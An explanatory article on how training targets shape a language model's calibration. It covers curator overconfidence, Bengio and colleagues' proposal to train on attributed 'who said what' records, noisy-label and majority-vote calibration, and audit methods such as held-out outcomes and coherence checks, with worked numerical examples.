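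A false entry in the answer key does more harm than a strict checker. If the key lists as true the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye, a model that is 100% confident gets the full reward of 1 for agreeing and −1 for correctly disagreeing. Scoring against outcomes protects against a curator's overconfidence only if the outcomes come from a source more reliable than the curator's beliefs.

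Calibration learned on subjects with answer keys may also fail to carry over to subjects without them. After training on HotpotQA, the RLCR model's confidences in competing answers to the same question added up to about 100% on that dataset, as they should when only one answer can be right. On other datasets they often added up to more, so the model was overconfident. Calibration error can be measured directly only where there is an answer key, as there was for these datasets. A model's good record in mathematics is weak evidence about its confidence in subjects without one.

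## Recording who claimed what instead of assigning a credence

If a curator gets a hard label, a credence or an answer key wrong, the model learns the error. A curator can avoid judging most claims by recording who made them instead. The record "the town's guidebook said in 2019 that the bridge is older than the church" is true if the guidebook said so, even if the church is older. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a model on such records and letting it infer how likely each claim is to be true.

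They call the conversion of ordinary text into such records epistemic contextualization. The curator states something as a plain fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. The model, which they call Scientist AI, treats "the bridge is older than the church" as a hidden variable, which is either true or false but does not appear in the data as a plain fact. They mainly want safety, through a predictor that can explain people's goals without adopting them, but the design also changes where a model's credences come from.

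### One claim and four records

Suppose the dataset contains four records about the bridge. The last column gives an invented likelihood ratio for each record, which is the record's probability if the bridge is older divided by its probability if it isn't.

| Record | Stored as | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The guidebook said that the bridge is older | Communication act | 2 |
| The town's website said the same | Communication act | 2, or 1 if it copied the guidebook |
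| A historian wrote, "I'm 90% sure the bridge is older" | Communication act | Depends on the historian's record |
| Tree rings date a bridge timber to after the church was built | Fact | 1/3 |

The timber is evidence against the claim but doesn't disprove it, because it may come from a later repair. Bayes' rule combines the records by multiplication, if each is independent of the others once the truth of the claim is fixed:

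odds that the claim is true = prior odds × product of the likelihood ratios

The historian's 90% enters this calculation only as part of what the historian wrote. Suppose measurements have settled many of the historian's other claims, half of which were true. If 90% of those marked "90% sure" were true, the new statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.10 = 9. If only 57% were true, as with the NATO officials' answers of 90%, the ratio is 0.57/0.43 = 1.33. With prior odds of 1 to 1, the probability that the bridge is older is then:

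| Historian's "90% sure" claims that were true | Website checked independently | Website copied the guidebook |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 86% |
| 57% | 64% | 47% |

A curator who copied the historian's number into the dataset would have trained the model towards 90% in all four cases. When the dataset instead records that the historian made the claim, the model can discount an overconfident source without a curator working out a correction from that source's track record. It can also use evidence that the historian never saw.

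### How the model learns about the hidden variable

A model can learn about a claim that nobody has labelled because the claim's truth helps to predict what people write. Suppose the guidebook would describe the bridge as older with probability 0.6 if that were true and 0.3 if it were false. A model that gives the claim 50% expects the guidebook's sentence with probability

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

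Raising the claim's probability would make the sentence easier to predict, so the sentence raises the hidden variable, but the prior keeps it below 100%. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is 0.30/0.45 = 67%, or odds of 2 to 1.

An exact calculation would have to cover every combination of hidden variables, and 30 true-or-false statements have more than a billion combinations. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second model, the Explainer, which proposes a few relevant hidden statements, such as "the website copied the guidebook". The main model estimates how likely these are and averages its answers over them. Suppose that, given all the records, it assigns equal probability to copying and independent checking, and treats it as certain that the historian is overconfident. Its answer is then the average of 64% and 47%, or about 55%.

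The Explainer can choose most of these statements freely. But whenever a source asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations. Otherwise, the model could learn to predict what guidebooks and historians write without estimating whether they are right.

### What the convergence claims assume

Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough computation, the model's answers would approach the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the prior and all the records. They require a training loss that reaches its minimum only at the posterior, but don't specify its formula. They assume that training gets close to this minimum, so that the share of users' questions the model answers with a noticeable error shrinks to zero.

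Given that assumption, they prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. If the model reports more than 95% for a claim whose posterior probability is below 90%, its error is more than five percentage points, and the assumption makes errors of that size vanishingly rare. The result covers the questions users typically ask, so the model could still be overconfident on unusual ones.

The posterior itself can be wrong. It approaches the truth as data accumulate only if the prior gives some probability to a correct causal model of the world and the data eventually reveal whatever observation can reveal about which model is correct. Even then, the posterior reaches certainty only on statements that can be deduced from the data, so the probability of a proposed cause of a war might stay at 60% forever. Bengio and colleagues point out that the statement "the posterior probability is between 55%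 and 65%" is either true or false, so a model could learn to get such intervals right.

An accurate posterior can therefore still be miscalibrated. Bayesian probabilities are calibrated on average over the worlds that the prior describes, and the real world may differ from most of them. If the prior treats historians as more reliable than they are, and measurements have settled few of their claims, even a perfectly trained model will be overconfident about those claims. Bengio and colleagues call a model "honest" if it reports the posterior without altering it strategically, and they accept that an honest model can be mistaken.

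### Factual wording in subjects without measurements

Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly every record would be a communication act, so the model would seldom see factual wording in its training data. If a user asked whether the bridge was older, the model might then answer with what people usually say about it. Bengio and colleagues reply that under the Explainer's rule, each assertion adds the truth of its claim as a hidden variable, which gives the model practice with factual wording in every subject. They also expect facts to be the simplest explanation of the text. If the bridge is older, that one fact can explain guidebooks, letters and translations that would otherwise each need a separate explanation.

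However, a widespread belief can explain the same texts just as simply. The hidden variable labelled "X is true" might come to mean "X is generally accepted", and these meanings differ when a misconception is common. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning when an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest. He thought it was unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and he suggested testing for it.

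Research on ordinary language models partly supports both sides. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model learned to distinguish true from false internally because doing so helped it predict the text. But Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained models similar to GPT-2 on synthetic text and concluded that they prefer correct statements only when the false alternatives are harder to compress. A model could therefore have no preference for the truth over a false but consistent set of beliefs.

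Measurements can settle such a disagreement. Most people in a dataset might say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but a calculation of how small the wall would look from there would count as a fact and contradict them. No comparable calculation exists for the causes of a war.

### What the curator still decides

The design removes the curator's credences but keeps some of the curator's judgment, including in the choice of prior. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours causal models with short descriptions, and they argue that it is neutral in the sense of not preferring any outcome in the world. It can still favour some sources over others, because the length of a description depends on the language used to write it. With little data, the weight given to a historian's claim depends largely on the prior.

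The choice of facts matters even more, because the theory treats every factual record as certain. If the laboratory mixed up two samples and dated the wrong timber, the factual record would be a hard label with the wrong answer, and no other evidence could lower its probability. The curator could instead write "the laboratory reported this date", which would let the model assign some probability to a mix-up, but the measurement would then become one more claim by a source. Bengio and colleagues expect errors in factual records to be rare, and recommend data-quality checks and more cautious answers where errors are possible. Their example of a verified fact, "The Earth orbits the Sun", is a conclusion drawn from many measurements, so someone has to decide when a scientific conclusion is secure enough to record as fact.

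The curator also chooses which sources to include. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with statements that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, while a model trained on attributed records would mainly learn more about the people who make it. This works only if the model recognises that the statements aren't independent. If it treated a thousand statements as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.01, they would multiply the odds that the Earth is flat by about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues say that attribution should partly protect against planted text, but they don't claim that it stops attacks that systematically affect the training data.

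Some sentences, such as "Red is the best color," express a preference and have no truth value. Philosophers disagree about whether others, such as "torture is wrong," can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues reply that the model can record who said these things without settling that question, since everyone can agree that the person said them. They don't guarantee that the model would find the moral truth, if there is one.

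It is also hard to judge how well the conversion would work, because Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but give no algorithm. A working program would have to split documents into separate claims, find each claim's source and decide which claims qualify as facts, across as much text as a language model trains on. Bengio and colleagues say to treat a statement as a communication act when in doubt, which makes the program less likely to label false statements as facts but also leaves fewer facts to anchor the other statements.

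### Tests of the design

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It proposes checking whether a model answers consistently when a question is paraphrased or translated, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" in subjects where it has mostly seen claims attributed to someone. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, listed no experiment on training with attributed records among its publications in November 2026.

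The closest experiment infers the truth of steps in an argument instead of claims by different sources. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, a paper that Bengio co-wrote, took chains of reasoning, corrupted some of the steps and tried to find the false ones. They treated the truth of each step as a hidden variable and used the correct final answer as the evidence. For each way of labelling the steps true or false, a language model supplies

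score = probability of the labels × probability of the correct answer, given the labels

The score is proportional to the posterior probability of the labels. Veracity Search starts with a quick guess at the labels, then flips one randomly chosen label at a time. It keeps every flip that raises the score and some that lower it, so it doesn't get stuck.

The table gives the share of steps that the method labelled correctly, compared with the best of four ways of asking the same model directly. The direct methods also saw the correct answer. Random labels would score about 0.5.

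| Task | Qwen3-8B, asked directly | Qwen3-8B, search | Llama-3-8B, asked directly | Llama-3-8B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic with invented terms (ProntoQA) | 0.692 | 0.945 | 0.536 | 0.964 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.695 | 0.751 | 0.568 | 0.646 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.590 | 0.931 | 0.535 | 0.903 |

So the models contained information about which steps were true that they didn't output when asked. The gain was smallest in mathematics, where finding a wrong calculation doesn't supply the right one.

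The search requires the correct answer, which a model usually won't have. Kim and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to judge the steps without seeing the answer, using labels that the search had found for 5,000 logic problems. On new problems with shorter and longer arguments, the fine-tuned model labelled about 96% of the steps correctly, compared with about 66% for direct questioning. Reversing the steps it marked as false raised the accuracy of the original model's conclusions from 54% to 87% on the shorter arguments and from 52% to 81% on the longer ones.

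These results show that a model can learn to infer hidden truth values from their consequences, but they provide little evidence about credences. The search used for training gradually concentrates on the most likely set of labels, so the fine-tuned model learns from hard labels instead of posterior probabilities. Kim and colleagues measured how many labels were right, not whether the model's probabilities were calibrated. Most of the errors were artificial, and the data contained no sources whose reliability the model had to learn.

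Evidence on how current models treat sources is discouraging. *Implicit meta-learning* found that models can learn during training to rely more on an accurate source, but they seem to make little use of a source's reliability when they read a claim in a prompt. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. It also cites a study in which models preferred institutions to individuals and social media until a less credible source repeated its claim several times. Being swayed by repetition in this way would be like counting the copied website in the bridge example as new evidence.

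*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) told two models that the claim had been verified or retrieved from a document, and the size of their change in belief still had no significant correlation with the source's reliability. This tested whether the models had treated "a source said X" as hearsay, which a sensible reader might ignore whoever the source is.

A model can fail here by misjudging a source, or by judging it correctly but not using that judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier work. It also stresses that credibility depends on the claim, so a historian who is reliable about bridges may be overconfident about wars. All these models had ordinary training, and Bengio and colleagues don't plan to start from such a model, so the failures don't refute their design. But discounting the historian's 90% requires judging how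 credible he is on that claim and using the judgment, and no one has yet shown that training on attributed records produces this skill.

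## Why copied overconfidence can pass a calibration test

Developers usually test a model on a part of the dataset that they set aside before training. If one curator wrote the whole dataset, the test targets contain the same errors as the training targets, and a model that has learned those errors gets a good score.

### Two references for the same model

In the example of 1,000 indistinguishable claims, 700 of them true, an overconfident curator gives every claim a credence of 0.9. Suppose the same curator also gives 0.9 to another 1,000 claims of this type, again with 700 true, and these become the test set. One model has trained on the curator's credences and another on resolved outcomes. This is how they look when the curator's credences are the reference:

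| Model trained on | Model reports | Curator's average credence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curator's credences | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Resolved outcomes | 70% | 90% | 0.20 |

With resolved outcomes as the reference, the two models change places:

| Model trained on | Model reports | Share of claims that are true | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curator's credences | 90% | 70% | 0.20 |
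| Resolved outcomes | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A developer who had only the curator's numbers would discard the accurate model. A larger test set would make this mistake look better supported, and a proper scoring rule would also favour the model that agrees with the curator.

Hard labels have the same weakness. If the curator had rounded all the claims up to "true", a model that reported 100% would match every held-out label, even though 300 of those labels are wrong.

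### Recalibration against annotators

In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) measured this effect on CIFAR-10N, which contains 50,000 small photographs, each with an official label and three labels from different people. They reduced the ten classes to "animal" and "vehicle", and took the probability of "animal" from an existing image model. They then sorted the photographs into ten bins by probability and replaced each probability with the average human answer in its bin. In another version, they first corrected the human answers for the annotators' estimated error rates.

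| Probabilities | ECE against annotators | ECE against official labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Fitted to annotators' answers | 0.005 | 0.044 |
| Fitted to corrected answers | 0.043 | 0.005 |

Fitting the probabilities to the annotators nearly eliminated the measured error while doubling the error against the official labels. To see why, suppose annotators answer "animal" for a share a of the vehicles and a share b of the animals. In a bin where a share m of the photographs show animals, the average answer is

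a + (b − a)m

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.90, a bin that is 98% animals gets an average answer of 88%. Random mistakes like these add doubt, so the model here probably copied underconfidence, but a test against the annotators' answers would miss copied overconfidence in the same way. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that when mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers, even a model that has learned the exact probabilities of the noisy labels is not calibrated to the clean ones.

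The correction reverses the formula by subtracting a from each answer and dividing by b − a. Hanada and Futami estimate a and b from how often annotators agree. This method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, which isn't true when they share a misconception.

Another remedy could make copied overconfidence worse. *LWCal* (2026) gives less weight to calibration labels that contradict the model's own predictions. This makes sense when the labels are wrong and the model is right. But if the model has copied a curator's overconfidence, the labels given less weight include the outcomes that would expose it.

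### Majority votes as the reference

When a dataset has several annotators per item, developers can test a model's calibration against either the majority answer or the full distribution of votes. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can look calibrated to the majority answers while being badly calibrated to the votes.

Their simplest demonstration uses three simulated clusters of points. In the middle cluster, 70% of the labels are one class and 30% are another, so the majority label is always the same. They trained a small network on majority labels, then applied temperature scaling, also fitted to majority labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.033 to 0.011 against the majority labels but rose from 0.063 to 0.096 against labels drawn from the full distribution.

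Fitting the temperature to majority labels makes it too low, because in the middle cluster those labels push the probability of the majority class towards 100% instead of 70%. For one network on CIFAR-10H, the best temperature was 2.03 with majority votes and 3.18 with all the votes. With two possible answers, these temperatures would turn a confidence of 99% into 91% and 81%, respectively. Tao and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the error on an item grows with annotators' disagreement about it.

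They compared calibration methods on four benchmarks, using two networks for each. The table gives the ECE against the distribution of annotators' labels for one network per benchmark. "Smoothed majority" means label smoothing, with the strength set by the model's average uncertainty.

| Benchmark | Annotators per item | Fitted to majority | Fitted to smoothed majority | Fitted to all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
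| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | About 51 people | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 100 people | 0.106 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 9 simulated | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.084 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 5 simulated | 0.223 | 0.051 | 0.039 |

Across the eight networks, fitting to all the votes reduced the error by 55–87% compared with temperature scaling on majority votes, and smoothing reduced it by 9–77%. The last column uses a more flexible method than temperature scaling, but flexibility doesn't explain the improvement, because the same method did worse than temperature scaling for seven of the eight networks when fitted to majority votes.

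Collecting the votes needn't be expensive, because temperature scaling with one randomly chosen annotator's label per item came within 0.006 of the ECE it reached with all the votes.

Majority labels were less harmful on the benchmarks than in the simulation. For all eight networks, temperature scaling on majority votes was better than no calibration. On ChaosNLI, for example, it lowered the score from 0.278 to 0.106. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) found a similar partial benefit for a model that rates the severity of cyberbullying. Calibration on majority labels improved its Brier score against the annotators' distribution from 0.294 to 0.182, compared with 0.137 for training on the distribution itself. Calibrating on majority labels can make an extremely overconfident model less so, but it leaves some of the overconfidence in place.

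The two skin benchmarks are weaker evidence because the simulated annotators' mistakes depend only on the diagnosis, not on how unclear the picture is. More importantly, Tao and colleagues draw their "true label" from the annotators' distribution, so their results show how well a model predicts annotators. That is the right test for an ambiguous sentence but not for a fact. The choice of reference can also reverse a comparison between training methods. In Kohli's experiment, hard labels gave the lower ECE when measured against majority answers, but soft labels gave the lower error when measured against the votes (0.031, compared with 0.090 for hard labels).

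In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) checked votes against reference answers in 39 datasets with human annotators. Vote shares had an average ECE of 0.120 and were generally too low. The Dawid–Skene method, which assumes one hidden correct label, had an average ECE of 0.136 and was generally too confident. A model that perfectly matched either the vote shares or the Dawid–Skene estimates would typically be miscalibrated about the correct answers.

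### Counterexamples and audits

A single fact can show that a hard label is wrong. Suppose the claim that a bridge is older than a church is labeled "true". If parish records show that the church is older, the curator can replace the label. The same discovery doesn't show that a credence of 0.9 was wrong, because one in ten claims given that credence should be false. It is only evidence about the whole group of claims given 0.9. It triples the odds that 70% of them are true rather than 90% (0.30/0.10 = 3), and each claim that turns out true then multiplies those odds by about 0.78 (0.70/0.90).

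This makes errors in hard labels quicker to find. If 30% of claims labelled "true" are false, checking five claims gives an 83% chance of finding at least one wrong label. It takes about 24 claims to have a similar chance of showing that a credence of 0.9 is too high.

A wrong hard label reveals little about the rest of the dataset. Suppose 10 of 100 claims labelled "true" turn out to be false. The curator may have been 90% sure of each claim and had to round up, or may have been certain of all 100. The labels are the same either way, so nobody can tell from them whether the curator was overconfident. Stored credences would have been 90% in the first case and 100% in the second, and comparing them with the outcomes would show that only the 100% was wrong.

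Stored credences are also easier to repair, because the curator can fit a correction to the claims that have been checked and then apply it to the rest. With hard labels, the curator can fix the checked claims but can at most apply the same amount of doubt to all the others.

With credences instead of true-or-false labels, it is harder to show that one label is wrong but easier to measure and correct a curator's general overconfidence. This requires keeping the original numbers and a record of who wrote them. Someone who has only the trained model can still find that its reports of 90% are too high, but can't tell whether the error came from a particular curator, the training method or unfamiliar questions.

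### How many outcomes to hold in reserve

The most direct test is to set aside some claims with resolved outcomes and keep them out of training. The number required depends on the size of the error. Suppose a model states a probability p₀ and the true frequency is p₁. For a test with a 5% chance of rejecting an accurate model and an 80% chance of detecting the error, the approximate number of claims is

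n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a stated probability of 0.90, this gives:

| True frequency | Resolved claims needed |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | About 24 |
| 0.80 | About 85 |
| 0.85 | About 315 |
| 0.88 | About 1,850 |

With 24 claims, a simple rule is to reject the stated confidence of 0.90 if six or more are false. This rule has a 2.8% chance of rejecting a model whose claims are true 90% of the time and a 77% chance of rejecting one whose claims are true only 70% of the time. Detecting an error of two percentage points, however, takes more claims than most budgets allow.

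The formula assumes the claims are independent, but twenty-four claims from the same guidebook might all be wrong for the same reason. If each source supplies six claims, and outcomes for claims from the same source have a correlation of 0.2, the test needs twice as many claims.

The outcomes used to test calibration can also be biased. COMPAS is a score that some American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) explains that the usual test of its calibration across racial groups supports it only as a predictor of rearrest. If police arrest one group more often for the same offences, a score can be calibrated to arrests but not to offending.

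### What other annotators can reveal

If outcomes are unavailable, a curator might compare the model's confidence with that of annotators whose answers weren't used in training. This can reveal errors that only the training annotators make. Suppose the curator labels a set of claims 0.95 and the model learns to do the same, while other annotators give the claims an average of 0.90 and only 70% are true. The comparison reveals only 5 of the model's 25 percentage points of overconfidence, because the other annotators share the remaining 20.

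Disagreement between two groups reveals more about their errors than agreement does. If their average credences for the same claims are 0.9 and 0.7, at least one group must be off by ten percentage points or more. If both average 0.9, both could be far off, and the comparison wouldn't show it.

It helps to choose new annotators with different information, such as historians who have read the parish records. Drawing them at random from the original pool, as Kohli did, tests whether a model predicts that pool. Baan and colleagues warn that even one pool may contain groups with different opinions, so the overall vote distribution may represent none of them.

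### Breaking the results down

A model can pass even a test on resolved outcomes if its errors cancel out, for example if its confidence is 20 points too high in history and 20 points too low in chemistry. Breaking the results down by subject reveals these errors, and breaking them down by source can reveal errors from an unreliable guidebook.

Each subject needs its own sample. Testing ten subjects at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each at the 0.5% level keeps that chance below 5% but raises the number of claims needed per subject from 24 to 38, or 380 in all.

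The test should also report the direction of the error, which ECE leaves out. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained classifiers on clean labels and on deliberately corrupted ones. With clean labels, the ECE was 0.070 and average confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy. With 10% of the labels corrupted, the ECE barely changed, at 0.064, but average confidence was 4.6 points below accuracy.

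If the curator has outcomes for some claims, they can also train a second model on those outcomes alone and compare its estimates with the original model's on unchecked claims. In the 1,000-claims example, the second model would give 70% and the original 90%, so the curator could look there first. The gap doesn't prove that the curator is wrong, because the second model's estimate would have a standard error of about nine points if it learned from only 24 relevant outcomes.

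### Coherence between related claims

Comparing a model's credences in opposite claims can reveal that they are inflated, even if we don't know which claim is true, as it did for Friedman's NATO officials. If the bridge and the church can't be the same age, a model that gives a 90% chance that the bridge is older and a 30% chance that the church is older must be wrong about at least one.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) traces the theory behind such tests to Bruno de Finetti, who studied forecasts for which another forecast scores better whatever happens. Here, lowering the two probabilities from 90% and 30% to 80% and 20% reduces the total Brier penalty by 0.02, whichever building is older.

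*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) used ten such rules. One says that the probability of two events both happening must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The paper measured violations by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model's forecasts. Across the forecasters tested, some of these measures correlated above 0.9 with the Brier score, so coherence can indicate early which forecaster is better. But adjusting a forecaster to remove its contradictions didn't improve its accuracy.

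*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) also found that making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. The original forecasts of future events came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, with access to news searches. Moving them to the nearest consistent set of probabilities improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A language model without special training also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4% worse. The largest improvement, 9.3%, came from a model that read the reasoning behind the forecasts and was trained, partly on outcomes, to reconcile them.

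Coherence tests best catch a tendency to believe whatever claim is presented, because that tendency raises the probabilities a model gives to both a claim and its opposite. They can miss probabilities that are too extreme in both directions. If the bridge is older in 70% of such cases, a model that gives a 90% probability that the bridge is older and a 10% probability that the church is older is wrong by 20 percentage points on both claims, but its answers still sum to 100%.
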